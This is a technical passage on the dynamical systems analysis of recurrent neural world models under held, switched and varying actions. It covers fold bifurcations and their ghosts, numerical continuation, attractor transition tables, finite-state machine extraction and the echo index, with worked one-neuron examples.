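The folds are at |a| = 0.533 for m = 2 and at |a| = 0.056 for m = 1.2. They meet in a cusp at m = 1, and when m is between −1 and 1, every action has a single stable fixed point. In a larger network, signals from the other neurons add to a, so the same action may push a neuron past its fold in some situations but not in others.

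### What remains after a fold

Just beyond the fold, the state lingers at the ghost that the low fixed point leaves behind, and how long it lingers depends on the distance past the fold. Set a = 0.533 + ε and let y = x + 0.707 be the distance from the merging point. For small y and ε, the map is approximately

y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.5ε + 1.414y_t²

The step is never zero, and it is smallest, at 0.5ε, where y = 0. Treating the steps as continuous motion, the time needed to pass through is the integral of 1/(0.5ε + 1.414y²) over all y, which is

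π/√(0.5 × 1.414 × ε) = 3.74/√ε

The delay is about 37 steps when ε = 0.01 and about 374 steps when ε = 0.0001. In a direct run at ε = 0.01, a state starting at −0.958 passes zero at step 35.

If ε is 0.04 or less, a state that starts at −0.958 is still negative after 15 steps, so a 15-step rollout looks much the same on either side of the fold. Gates lengthen the delay further. If the neuron keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step, as a GRU unit does when its update gate is at 0.9, the state moves only a tenth as far per step and the 37 steps become about 370.

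The factor 3.74 is specific to this neuron, but the inverse square root holds for every generic fold in a smooth continuous-time system, whatever the number of state variables (*Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, 2008). Canela, Alsedà and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification*, explain it for a map. After the two fixed points merge, they remain solutions of the equation but become complex numbers. In the one-neuron example at ε = 0.01, the eigenvalues at these complex points correspond to a rotation of about 0.168 radians per step. A full turn at that rate takes 37 steps, which is the delay.

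*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) defines a ghost more strictly for larger systems, as a slow point that is stable in every direction except the direction of motion. Nearby states then funnel into a narrow channel, where they follow the one-variable equation dκ/dt = r + κ². Here κ is the position along the channel and r is the distance past the fold. A slow point without this stability may delay only the few trajectories that pass close to it.

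Trained networks can use ghosts as timers. Dinc and colleagues gave their one-variable model a task in which the output had to switch on after a delay T. The delay varies as 1/√r, so doubling it requires dividing r by four, and long delays leave r very close to the fold. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), the effective learning rate for a similar model falls as T^−4. A learning step that is slightly too large can change the delay enormously, or move r back across the fold so that the output never switches on. If a world model has learned to time an event in this way, a small change in the held action could have the same effects.

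A ReLU network can lose a fixed point without any eigenvalue approaching 1. As the action varies, the fixed point moves in a straight line until a unit's input changes sign. At that boundary between two linear regions, it may meet an unstable fixed point and vanish. Near the boundary, the state's change per step behaves like ε + k|y|, for some constant k, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. An analyst who studies a ReLU copy of a GRU could therefore underestimate how long the GRU lingers near a vanished fixed point.

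After the delay, the state of a single neuron goes to the only attractor left. A larger network may have several attractors left. *Scaling Properties of Saddle-Node Bifurcations on Fractal Basin Boundaries* studies folds that occur where the basins of other attractors are finely interleaved. Which attractor the state reaches then depends on how fast the parameter sweeps through the fold, and is hard to predict.

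### Bifurcation surfaces in input space

When the action is a single number, folds occur at isolated values of it. When the action consists of several numbers, folds form curves or surfaces that divide the action space into regions, and the number and stability of the fixed points stay the same within each region. Haschke and Steil found a way to calculate these surfaces for networks of the form x_{t+1} = tanh(Wx_t + a) in which every neuron has its own input.

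Their method works because the derivative of tanh at a fixed point is 1 − x_i² for neuron i. Call this number ψ_i. The Jacobian is then the matrix W with row i multiplied by ψ_i, so the bifurcation conditions can be written without mentioning the input at all:

1. Solve the condition for the ψ values. For a fold it is det(J − I) = 0, and for period doubling det(J + I) = 0. For Neimark–Sacker it is a similar determinant, built from products of pairs of eigenvalues.
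2. Turn each ψ_i back into a state, x_i = ±√(1 − ψ_i).
3. Recover the input from a = atanh(x) − Wx.

For the single neuron with W = 2, the fold condition is 2ψ − 1 = 0, so ψ = ½, x = ±0.707 and a = ∓0.533, as before. The Neimark–Sacker test can give false positives, because a pair of real eigenvalues such as 2 and 0.5 also has a product of 1.

Each ψ_i allows two signs for x_i, so with n neurons, one surface in the space of ψ values becomes up to 2^n branches in input space, or up to 8 for three neurons and 1,024 for ten. Haschke and Steil consider it infeasible to compute and draw the full diagram for more than three neurons. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) extends the approach to continuous time and to points such as cusps, where the surfaces meet, and works through circuits of up to four neurons.

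The surfaces are useful for designing small networks. Haschke and Steil fed their oscillating pair into a third neuron with a self-connection strong enough for hysteresis. The pair's inputs switched the oscillation on and off, while the third neuron's own input smoothly varied the amplitude of that neuron's oscillation. Slowly raising and then lowering that input made the network jump between two stable oscillations, just as the single neuron jumps between two fixed points.

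A world model usually has thousands of neurons and only a few action channels. The neurons then receive Ba + b, where B has one column per channel, so the possible inputs form a flat, low-dimensional slice through the full input space. The slice meets the bifurcation surfaces in isolated points if there is one channel and in curves if there are two. These intersections are easy to draw but still hard to find. Haschke and Steil point out that the complicated structure persists within the slice, because it comes from the number of neurons and not from the number of inputs. The slice may miss most of the 2^n branches, and the analyst cannot tell in advance from the formula which ones it crosses.

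Common world models add two difficulties. In a GRU, the action also enters the reset gate, so a single inverse function no longer recovers the action from the state. And when actions are discrete, the model receives only a few isolated points of the slice, so an exact bifurcation at one of them would be a coincidence. The surfaces between two points still determine which fixed points of one action correspond to fixed points of the other.

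### Following a branch numerically

For larger networks, the practical method is numerical continuation. It starts from a known fixed point, changes the action slightly, and uses dx*/da to predict the fixed point's new position. Newton's method then corrects the prediction by repeatedly solving a linear approximation of the fixed-point equation. This simple form of continuation fails at a fold, because no nearby fixed point exists once the action passes it.

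Pseudo-arclength continuation avoids the problem by treating the action as another unknown. It steps along the tangent to the curve of pairs (x, a), so a can decrease again after the fold. In the one-neuron example, a single run finds all three fixed points because it starts at x = −0.958, follows the low branch to a = 0.533, then the unstable branch back to a = −0.533, and then the high branch.

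Farrell, Beentjes and Birkisson (2016), in *The computation of disconnected bifurcation diagrams*, stress that the method's main weakness is that it finds only the part of the diagram connected to the starting point. For example, if we add a second neuron, z_{t+1} = tanh(2z_t), which the action does not affect, to the one-neuron example, there are nine fixed points at a = 0. They lie on three separate curves, one for each fixed value of z, so a run that starts on one curve finds only three of the nine, however far it goes.

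The remedy that Farrell and colleagues propose is deflation. Suppose Newton's method has found a fixed point x₁. They multiply the residual f(x, a) − x by

1/‖x − x₁‖² + 1

which grows without limit near x₁ and so keeps the residual from approaching zero there. Newton's method, run again from the same guess, cannot return to x₁. If it converges, it has found a new fixed point. The algorithm repeats this at each action value until no guess leads anywhere new, then moves to the next value. It can still miss branches, since nobody can decide in general whether Newton's method will eventually converge from a given guess. A small closed loop of fixed points that lies entirely between two action values would also escape it.

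*Bifurcation curve detection with deflation for multiparametric PDEs* (2026) combines deflation with arclength continuation to trace bifurcation curves over several parameters. An action with two or more channels would require the same kind of tracing, although the paper studies partial differential equations, not neural networks.

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, use the same kind of path-following to find fixed points when the input does not change. They choose a direction c and look for every state v at which the network's step points along it, forwards or backwards:

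tanh(Wv) − v = αc

The solutions usually form curves, called the directional fiber of c, and the fixed points are the points on it where α = 0. For an invertible W, a proof shows how long each numerical step can be and still land where a perfect traversal would. The proof also requires the curve to have a single well-defined tangent at the current point.

Rearranging the equation gives tanh(Wv) − αc = v, so the fiber is the curve of fixed points of a network that adds −αc to the state after applying tanh. Most recurrent networks add the input before applying tanh, as in tanh(Wx + Ba), which gives a different curve. A change of variables to y = Wx + Ba makes the two curves agree. Under a held action, y_{t+1} = W tanh(y_t) + Ba, so the action term is now added after tanh. If a is a single number, the fiber of this new map in the direction of B is the curve of fixed points as a varies. The ReLU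 networks of the previous section already have this form, but GRUs do not.

The complete fiber contains every fixed point, but it may consist of several separate pieces, and a traversal follows only one. On one network of 64 neurons, Katz and Reggia's traversal found 694 fixed points that a standard search missed, and the standard search found 476 that the traversal missed. Using both methods finds more fixed points than using either alone, though the combined list may still be incomplete.

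Continuation would have a much better start with a complete list of the fixed points at one action. For piecewise-linear networks whose connection matrix has low rank, *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) limits the sign patterns that need checking and finds all the fixed points. In a network with 17 fixed points, an approximate search generally missed some when given the same number of matrix inversions. Following all 17 as the action varies would still miss any pair that a fold later creates on a separate curve.

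### Interpolating between the inputs of trained networks

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) contains the closest experiments to a comparison of two discrete actions. It trained networks on up to 15 tasks, such as remembering a direction and later pointing towards or away from it. An input vector with a single 1 among zeros encoded the current task, the same way a joystick action is encoded. Apart from noise, inputs stayed constant within each phase of a task.

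One study compared two inputs by moving from one to the other along a straight line in steps of 0.05 and searching for fixed points at each step. In a network trained only to remember a direction and then report it, a ring of approximate fixed points held the memory. The ring was present at every step between the input for remembering and the input for responding, and only rotated from an orientation that did not affect the output to one that did.

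During the stimulus phase, a network trained on both the "towards" and "away" tasks had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them for each intermediate input. All three persisted across tasks, but the unstable point moved far enough to send the state to a different stable point in each task. The network therefore gave opposite answers without any bifurcation, so looking only for fixed points that appear or vanish would have missed the cause.

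Other pairs of tasks did show a bifurcation. One pair consisted of a delayed response away from the stimulus and an immediate response towards it. Along the line between their inputs, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location, and its largest eigenvalue crossed 1. Driscoll and colleagues identified this point by running the network and taking the fixed point nearest to the final state. The jump alone could also mean that the state had crossed a basin boundary while both fixed points survived. Tracking each point from its own end of the line would show which had happened.

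Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that a different path between the same inputs might avoid the bifurcation. In the one-neuron example with an adjustable weight, the state can pass smoothly from low to high if m first drops below 1, then a changes, and then m rises again. A bifurcation on one path is therefore weak evidence that two inputs do not share a fixed point, although a smooth path is good evidence that they do. The intermediate inputs are an analytical device. The networks were never trained on them, and an agent with discrete actions could never send them.

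### When a continuous attractor breaks up

Some networks store a continuous quantity, such as an angle, on a curve of fixed points called a continuous attractor. A state moved to another point on the curve stays there, so J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point, and the formula for dx*/da fails all along the curve. Almost any change in the action or the weights destroys the curve of fixed points.

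Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, show that the damage is much smaller than this suggests. In one example, a six-neuron model of how a fruit fly tracks its heading has a ring of fixed points. After small random changes to the weights, between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points remained. The ring survived as a path that nearby states still approached quickly and then drifted along slowly.

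A theorem by Neil Fenichel explains why. Suppose the curve is closed or otherwise bounded, and states approach it at a rate that stays above some positive minimum. Then after any sufficiently small smooth change to the equations, a nearby curve of the same shape remains. It still attracts states, and trajectories on it stay on it, though they may leave at its ends. States drift along it at a speed proportional to the size of the change. The theorem applies to continuous time and covers any such change, including holding a slightly different input.

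Ságodi and colleagues also show that the resulting memory error, averaged over the stored values, is at most the elapsed time multiplied by the fastest drift on the curve. In a map with a drift of at most 0.001 per step, a stored value would therefore move by at most 0.015 in a 15-step rollout, whether the ring had 4 fixed points, 12 or none.

They tested this on plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64, 128 or 256 units, trained to remember an angle or to track a heading. All the solutions they found had a slow ring, most often with alternating stable points and saddles along it. Over the 256 steps for which they had trained the heading networks, the error stayed within the bound. Over unlimited time, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Two networks that performed equally well in training could therefore have very different errors if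 the input is held for much longer.

The theorem gives no bound on how small a change has to be, and the difference between two joystick actions may be far too large for the theorem to apply. The ring that Driscoll and colleagues followed survived a complete change of input, from remembering to responding, but that network had been trained to use it under both inputs. Training does not similarly push a world model to preserve a slow ring under an action that is rarely held for long in the training data.

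## Switching between a few discrete actions

A model with a finite action set is a family of frozen maps, one map f_a for each action a, and each step applies one of them. Taking action a and then action b sends x to f_b(f_a(x)), which usually differs from f_a(f_b(x)), the result of taking them in the opposite order.

Much of this complexity disappears if the agent holds each action until the state settles near one of that action's attractors. When the action changes, the attractor the state approaches next depends only on which of the new action's basins contains the old attractor.

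### The attractor transition table

Ashwin and Ceni (2023) organise this information as a table in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*. For attractor j of action i and a next action k, the entry P(i, j, k) is the attractor of k whose basin contains j. Filling in each entry takes one long run of a frozen map. If each of 18 actions has three attractors, there are 54 attractors and 918 entries for switches to a different action.

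The one-neuron model x_{t+1} = tanh(2x_t + a) with the actions −1, 0 and 1 has four attractors:

| Settled state | Then hold a = −1 | Then hold a = 0 | Then hold a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.995 (under a = −1) | −0.995 | −0.958 | 0.995 |
| −0.958 (under a = 0) | −0.995 | −0.958 | 0.995 |
| 0.958 (under a = 0) | −0.995 | 0.958 | 0.995 |
| 0.995 (under a = 1) | −0.995 | 0.958 | 0.995 |

This table is a finite-state machine, which has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input. The machine's states are the attractors, and its inputs are the held actions. If only the sign of x matters, the four states merge into two, low and high, so the neuron stores one bit. Holding a = 1 sets the state to high, a = −1 sets it to low, and a = 0 leaves it unchanged.

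The machine makes one transition per hold, however long the hold lasts, so it can be wrong when holds are short. Starting from −0.958, one step of a = 1 brings the neuron to −0.724 and a second brings it to −0.420. If the agent then returns to a = 0, the state falls back to low, although according to the table it should go to high. The state crosses zero only on a third step of a = 1.

The time between holds matters too. If the agent repeats one step of a = 1 followed by two steps of a = 0, the state stays low forever, cycling through −0.711, −0.890 and −0.945. If it alternates single steps of a = 1 and a = 0, the state rises slowly, passes zero at step 33 and ends up high.

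### What long holds guarantee

Ashwin and Ceni prove two theorems about when the table can be trusted. They make four assumptions about the maps:

- Each map is smooth and, almost everywhere, locally invertible.
- Each has a finite number of stable fixed points, none with an eigenvalue of absolute value 1.
- The basins of these points fill the state space, except for a set of zero volume.
- No attractor of one action lies on a basin boundary of another.

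The third assumption rules out actions under which the model oscillates. Ashwin and Ceni point out that a cycle under one action can lie across several basins of another. Where the model ends up after switching actions then depends on when the switch happens, so a single table entry cannot describe the result.

Given an action sequence and a starting attractor, the table determines every later attractor. Suppose E different sequences of attractors fit the table over the whole past and future of the action sequence. By their Theorem 2.3, if every hold is long enough, at least E stable responses coexist. They call the number of stable responses the echo index.

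The proof puts a small ball around each attractor. A long enough hold moves every state in the old attractor's ball into the new attractor's ball and shrinks the distances between those states by a fixed factor. After many holds, states that began in the same ball have converged on a single trajectory. In the one-neuron model with only the actions 0 and 0.3, for example, the low attractor of each action lies in the low basin of the other, and the same is true of the high attractors. Every sequence of long holds therefore has at least two stable responses.

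Theorem 2.4 covers the case where one action has a single fixed point that attracts the whole state space. With long enough holds, there is only one response, because each hold of this action erases the effect of what came before. In a world model, a long hold of such an action would reset the imagined state, so that it no longer depended on what the agent had done before.

The reset has to keep recurring, and the theorem requires long holds for the other actions as well as the resetting one. In the one-neuron model, a step moves nearby states further apart whenever it ends with |x| below 0.707. From any state in that range, the agent can choose an action from −1, 0 and 1 that keeps the next state in the range. It can do this indefinitely and so undo any amount of contraction from an earlier hold of a = 1.

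Both theorems apply to sequences of unlimited length, but neither gives a formula for the minimum hold. The minimum depends on how slowly states settle and how close the attractors are to basin boundaries. For a GRU that settles slowly, the theorems may cover only holds much longer than the agent would use.

### How long is long enough

Ashwin and Ceni tested this on a network of two neurons with the update

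x_{t+1} = 0.75x_t + 0.25 tanh(Wx_t + a)

Here W is diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 1.75, so the neurons do not affect each other. The two actions are (0.25, 0.05) and (−0.25, −0.5). The first gives the network two stable fixed points with a saddle between them, and the second gives it a single stable fixed point, where both neurons are negative.

Only the second neuron can store anything. Ceni's formula gives folds at inputs of ±0.362 for a self-connection of 1.75. The second action's input of −0.5 is slightly past the fold, so the upper fixed point no longer exists, but its ghost still slows the state down. Ashwin and Ceni estimate that it takes about 30 consecutive steps of the second action to empty the upper half of the state space. Direct calculation agrees, since the second neuron needs about 27 steps to cross the boundary from its upper stable value of 0.933 and about 29 from the top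 edge at 1.

They then drove the network with random action sequences. They varied the minimum hold of the first action and the maximum hold of the second, while fixing the first action's maximum at 40 steps and the second's minimum at one. Once a hold reached its minimum, the chance of each further repetition was 0.9 for the first action and 0.95 for the second. For each setting, they ran the network from 50 initial states spread evenly over the state space and counted the clusters at the end.

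After 100 steps, the 50 states had often not collapsed into one or two clusters, so the estimated count was too high. After 1,000 steps, the estimates were one or two, but some estimates of two were spurious. These occurred when the second action could be held for a long time. After 2,000 steps, a clear boundary separated settings with one response from those with two.

Convergence is slow because long holds of the second action are rare. Even when the limits allow a hold of 30 steps, the probability of reaching that length is only 0.95^29, or about 23 per cent, so a run of 100 steps may not contain one. A short simulation can therefore show two responses where a longer one would show that the past is eventually erased.

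When the second action's maximum hold was above 30, long runs always ended with one response. Some settings with a shorter maximum did too, if the first action's minimum hold was small, so no single number of steps separates safe holds from unsafe ones. Several incomplete descents can evidently add up when the state has too little time to climb back, as they do in the one-neuron model when a = 0 and a = 1 alternate.

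### Two simple actions with infinitely many responses

One might expect the table to give the exact number of responses. Ashwin and Ceni give a counterexample, built from the function

F(x) = x + x² sin(π/x), with F(0) = 0

Let f equal F between −1 and 1, and continue it outside that range as straight lines of slope 0.5. The two actions apply f with a shift, one after it and the other before it:

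f_0(x) = f(x) + 1

f_1(x) = f(x − 1)

Every state converges to a fixed point at 3 under f_0 alone, and to one at −2 under f_1 alone (the paper prints 2, apparently missing a minus sign). Both points are stable, with eigenvalue 0.5. The table has one attractor per action, so only one attractor sequence is possible.

Now suppose the agent alternates the two actions. Two steps give

f_1(f_0(x)) = f((f(x) + 1) − 1) = f(f(x))

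The shifts cancel, so the state can stay near zero, where sin(π/x) oscillates infinitely often. The fixed points of f at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are all unstable. But for every large even n, f swaps a stable pair of values near 1/n. Near 1/100, the pair is 0.00994 and 0.01004. Applying f twice returns each value to itself, so both are stable fixed points of the alternating sequence. There are infinitely many such pairs, so there are infinitely many stable responses.

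Inspecting each action separately is not enough to determine what happens when the agent alternates between them, even if the inspection finds every fixed point, eigenvalue and basin without error. Those properties describe only what happens when the agent repeats f_0 or repeats f_1. The alternating agent applies the composition of the two, which has its own fixed points. An analyst could also search the compositions, but there are as many of them as there are action sequences. Even among linear maps, two stable matrices can have an unstable product, and the joint spectral radius accounts for this possibility.

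Theorem 2.4 still applies here, since each action has a single global attractor. In Ashwin and Ceni's simulations, holding each action for two steps seemed enough to leave only one response.

The infinite number depends on a function with infinitely many wiggles, which a trained network would not have. A milder version of this problem occurs in the one-neuron model. Under a = 1 every state goes to 0.995, and under a = −1 every state goes to −0.995. If the agent alternates between them in blocks of three steps, two stable responses coexist. At the end of each a = 1 block, one response is at 0.995 and the other is at 0.053. The second has only just crossed zero, and the next block sends it back down. Blocks of four steps still give two responses. If every block lasts at least five steps, only one remains, because each block then shrinks the difference between the remaining states more than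 tenfold.

### Regions instead of attractors

In the 1990s, researchers studied the same kind of system with symbols in place of actions. They trained recurrent networks to classify strings of symbols by whether they belonged to a regular language, a set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise. Tino, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated each symbol as a separate dynamical system.

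A machine has a loop on a symbol if reading that symbol leaves it in the same state. In the experiments, loops appeared in the network as stable fixed points of the symbol's map. When repeating a symbol took the machine through several states and back to the first, the network had a stable periodic orbit. The one-neuron model fits this pattern, since a = 0 has one loop at the low state and another at the high state.

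Tino, Horne and Giles (1995) point out in *Fixed Points in Two-Neuron Discrete Time Recurrent Networks* that a network with small random initial weights has only one basin, so it must go through several bifurcations during training to acquire these attractors and learn the machine. When both neurons excite themselves and influence each other in the same way, new stable points appear through a fold bifurcation.

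Some trained networks handled short strings correctly but failed on long ones. Tino, Horne and colleagues found that regions that at first acted as machine states gradually stopped doing so as the network read the same symbol repeatedly. Slow points could cause this failure, because a memory stored on them eventually drifts away.

A condition on regions of the network's state space can rule this out. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN means discrete-time recurrent neural network) gives conditions for a network to behave exactly like a given machine. Each machine state q has its own region X_q, and the regions do not overlap. The network must start in the region for the machine's starting state and produce the right output in each region. For every state q and symbol k, the map f_k must also send all of X_q into the region for the machine's next state. By induction, the network then matches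 the machine on strings of any length.

This check does not require the state to settle, so Ashwin and Ceni's counterexample does not apply to it. In the one-neuron model, take x < 0 and x > 0 as the two regions. Holding a = 0 keeps the state in its current region. Three steps of a = 1 bring every state above 0.039, and further steps keep it positive. The same is true of a = −1 with the signs reversed. So if the agent always holds 1 and −1 for at least three steps, the low/high machine is correct at the end of every hold, however long the sequence, provided the state does not start at exactly zero. This includes the alternating blocks of three steps, where two responses coexist, because both have the right sign at the end of each block.

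To cover shorter holds, the machine would also need a counter for how long the current action has lasted.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved in the other direction that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest machine that can perform it. The proof of a corollary, that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations, was faulty, and Casey (1998) replaced it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. These results assume a network that already computes correctly, so they cannot show that a particular trained network will keep doing so on untested strings.

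### Built networks, trained networks and noise

In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1994) showed how to build a network that correctly simulates a finite-state machine on strings of any length. The network has one neuron for each machine state and one for the output. A state neuron is near 1 when the machine is in its state and near 0 otherwise. For each transition from state j to state i, a weight of +H switches neuron i on and a weight of −H switches neuron j off. Every bias is −H/2.

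Without interference from other neurons, a signal x changes at each step to

1/(1 + e^{H(1 − 2x)/2})

If H is 4 or less, the only fixed point is 0.5 and the bit fades. If H is greater than 4, there are two stable fixed points, one on each side of 0.5. At H = 6 they are 0.07 and 0.93, and a signal that drifts slightly from either one moves back toward it at the next step. Small signals from neurons that should be off can still add up. Omlin and Giles bound their total effect and prove that, with a large enough H, the network accepts exactly the same strings as the machine.

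In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the networks for machines with 10, 100 and 1,000 states all made no errors once H was a little above 6. The worst-case analysis had required an H of 13.8 for the 100-state machine. Machines in which many states lead to the same next state needed a larger H.

The proof applies to networks with weights set by hand. Omlin and Giles say they do not claim that training can find such a solution, and a world model gets its weights from training.

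The evidence on trained networks is more mixed. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise to the activation function. In response, the neurons moved to the flat ends of their range, and the network's states formed separate clusters. States displaced by random perturbations returned to their clusters, and the networks remained stable on very long strings. These results are encouraging, but testing more strings cannot prove that every transition stays inside its cluster.

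In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for a simple function that would map the network's state to the machine's state. The function they found identified groups of machine states instead of individual ones. A machine recovered from a trained network this way may therefore be coarser than the one that generated the training data. A group that contains both safe and unsafe states is useless for a safety proof.

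Noise also limits which languages a network can recognise when strings can be any length. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that if every unit has Gaussian noise, then for strings longer than some length r, only the last r symbols can affect the network's decision. Such a network can recognise strings that end in 0 but not strings that begin with 0. This is because Gaussian noise can, with small probability, move the state almost anywhere. At each step there is at least a fixed chance c that the new state is drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the old one, so the influence of the past is multiplied by at most 1 − c.

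The limit may be very far away. If c is one in a million, the bound on the remaining influence takes about 690,000 steps to halve. If the noise is bounded and small enough, the limit disappears and networks can recognise every regular language.

In an RSSM, noise reaches h only through the deterministic update, so the theorem does not apply directly.

### Short pulses and excitable networks

Many agents rest most of the time and act in short bursts. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) studied networks whose input is zero except for pulses lasting one step. An excitable network attractor consists of the stable fixed points under zero input and the connections between them that a large enough push can activate. The threshold of a connection is the shortest distance from one stable point to the other's basin of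 attraction. The input-driven threshold is the size of the smallest displacement into that basin that an actual input can cause, so it is never smaller than the first threshold.

For a longer burst, the strength needed depends on how long it lasts. In the one-neuron model at rest under a = 0, the weakest action that moves the state from low to high is:

| Steps held | Weakest action that switches the state |
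|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| no limit | just above 0.53 |

The last value is the fold, and a one-step pulse has to be more than three times as strong to have any lasting effect.

To find the connections in a trained network, Ceni and colleagues search for the fixed points under zero input. They then record the directions in which pulses displace the state near each stable point, lay a grid of starting states over those directions, and run the network from each starting state to see where it settles. In a network of 500 neurons trained to remember two bits, the fixed points lay in a plane, but the pulses that switched between them moved the state out of that plane. An analysis of the plane alone would have missed how the switching worked.

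The method explained a specific error in one network, where training had created two stable points that the task did not need. Around step 13,200, a pulse sent the state to one of them, and the network output about (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1). The average error on the task was only about 0.001, so it did not reveal the extra states.

The connections also helped explain robustness. Two networks had almost equal training errors, but one broke down when the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.08, while the other lasted until 0.14. The less robust network had two connections that the task did not require, and the other had none. The explanation is plausible because noise can more easily push a network into a nearby basin, but the comparison covers only two networks.

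Unlike the region condition, this method gives no guarantee that holds for strings of every length. A coarse grid can miss a narrow basin, and the thresholds assume that the state has settled before each pulse. In these experiments, a pulse came with probability 0.1 at every step, so about one pulse in ten was followed immediately by another.

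## Inputs that change at every step

A fixed point is defined for a single map, with the action held constant. If the action changes at every step, the model applies a different map each time, and a state that one map leaves unchanged will usually move under the next, so the state may never settle. The model's response is still well defined as a trajectory of states corresponding to the whole sequence of actions.

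### Entire solutions and the echo state property

Take a linear model with one state variable, x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + a_t. Holding a gives a fixed point at 2a. If a varies, the trajectory

x_t = a_{t−1} + 0.5a_{t−2} + 0.25a_{t−3} + ...

satisfies the update rule at every t, however far back or forward one looks. A trajectory with this property is an entire solution for that input sequence. Under a held action, a fixed point is an entire solution that never moves.

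The definition covers the infinite past because any starting state gives a trajectory that obeys the rule from then on. In the linear model, adding c × 0.5^t to the trajectory above gives another solution, but the added part doubles with every step into the past. A tanh network keeps its state between −1 and 1, so it can't have solutions that grow without limit in this way.

We can find the entire solutions by starting the model from every possible state at a time s and applying the actions up to a later time t. Moving s further back can shrink the set of states that the model reaches at t, but never enlarge it. The states that remain for every earlier s make up the pullback attractor at time t. In *Echo State Property Linked to an Input*, Manjunath and Jaeger (2013) prove that if the state space is closed and bounded, these are exactly the states that entire solutions pass through at time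 t, and at least one entire solution exists.

A model has the echo state property for a given input sequence if it has exactly one entire solution for that sequence. The present state then depends only on past inputs, not on the starting state. The one-neuron model x_{t+1} = tanh(2x_t + a_t) has the property when a is held at 1 but not when a is held at 0, because each of the three fixed points for a = 0 is an entire solution.

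An older definition required the property for every input sequence within a given range. Manjunath and Jaeger object that the range often includes zero, and a tanh network is most likely to lose the property under constant zero input because tanh is steepest there. Researchers therefore scaled down the weights to handle an input the network might never receive. Under the newer definition, the maps may push states apart for a while, as long as they contract overall in the long run.

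Manjunath and Jaeger also prove a zero-one law. If the inputs come from an ergodic source (roughly, a random source whose long-run statistics are the same in almost every run), the network has the echo state property with probability one or zero. This would cover an agent that picks actions at random without looking at the state. The law is less useful for a planner, which searches for unusual sequences and may well choose one of the exceptions, which together have probability zero.

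There is also a catch in the word "attractor". Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, illustrate it with a system due to Kloeden and others:

x_{t+1} = tanh(a_t x_t/(1 + |x_t|))

The input is 1/1.5 at all times before zero and 1.5 from then on. The only entire solution is x = 0, so the system has the echo state property for this input. The origin attracts nearby states before time zero but repels them afterwards, and every nonzero state then ends up near 0.41 or −0.41. Pullback attraction describes the state at a fixed time as the starting time moves further into the past, and here it doesn't show how states behave later.

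*Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) distinguishes forward attraction from pullback attraction. In forward attraction, two states that start at the same time and receive the same inputs approach each other as time passes. In pullback attraction, the end time is fixed and the start time moves back. The conflict between the two in Kloeden's example depends on testing only one input sequence. Holding the input at 1.5 for all time would give three constant solutions. If the echo state property holds for every input sequence with values in a closed and bounded set, the single response also attracts forwards in time. Ceni and colleagues confirm this with a new proof of an earlier result by Jaeger.

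### The echo index

Many useful networks have several responses to the same input. Ceni and colleagues count these responses using uniformly attracting entire solutions. Such a solution has a neighbourhood at every time step from which states converge to it, at a speed that does not depend on when they start. The echo index is n if n of these solutions stay a minimum distance apart and together attract almost every starting state. The index is undefined if the model has another kind of attractor, such as a chaotic set.

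The echo index can be larger than the number of attractors under a held action. The neuron x_{t+1} = tanh(−2x_t) has one attractor, a stable cycle that alternates between 0.958 and −0.958. Its echo index is 2 because the state can be at 0.958 on either even or odd steps.

Unstable entire solutions lie between two stable responses and play the same role as saddles in a frozen map. Ceni and colleagues drove a two-neuron network with a random sequence of two inputs and started it from two states 10^−11 apart, on either side of the moving basin boundary. The trajectories practically coincided for about 230 steps, then went to different responses. The delay is consistent with the network's weights, which allow a small difference to grow by at most 12.5 per cent per step, so a difference of 10^−11 needs at least 195 steps to reach 0.1.

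The same weights can have a different echo index for different inputs. Ceni and colleagues show this with one neuron,

x_{t+1} = tanh(1.01x_t + w u_t)

where u_t is random between −1 and 1 and w sets its strength. Without input, there are stable fixed points near 0.17 and −0.17. The fold formula given earlier for a single neuron puts the folds at inputs of ±0.00066, which they round to 0.0007.

| Input strength w | Echo index | Behaviour |
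|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 2 | stays near 0.17 or near −0.17 |
| 0.01 | 1 | switches between the two neighbourhoods |
| 0.05 | 1 | wanders around zero |

At w = 0.0006 no input can reach a fold, so both responses persist for any input sequence. Above the fold value, the order of the inputs matters as well as their size. If the input alternates between +0.01 and −0.01, each input cancels the one before, and the state stays near 0.17 or −0.17 indefinitely. The echo index is then 2, whereas the random sequence of the same strength gave 1. Ashwin and Ceni found a similar dependence on how long each input is held.

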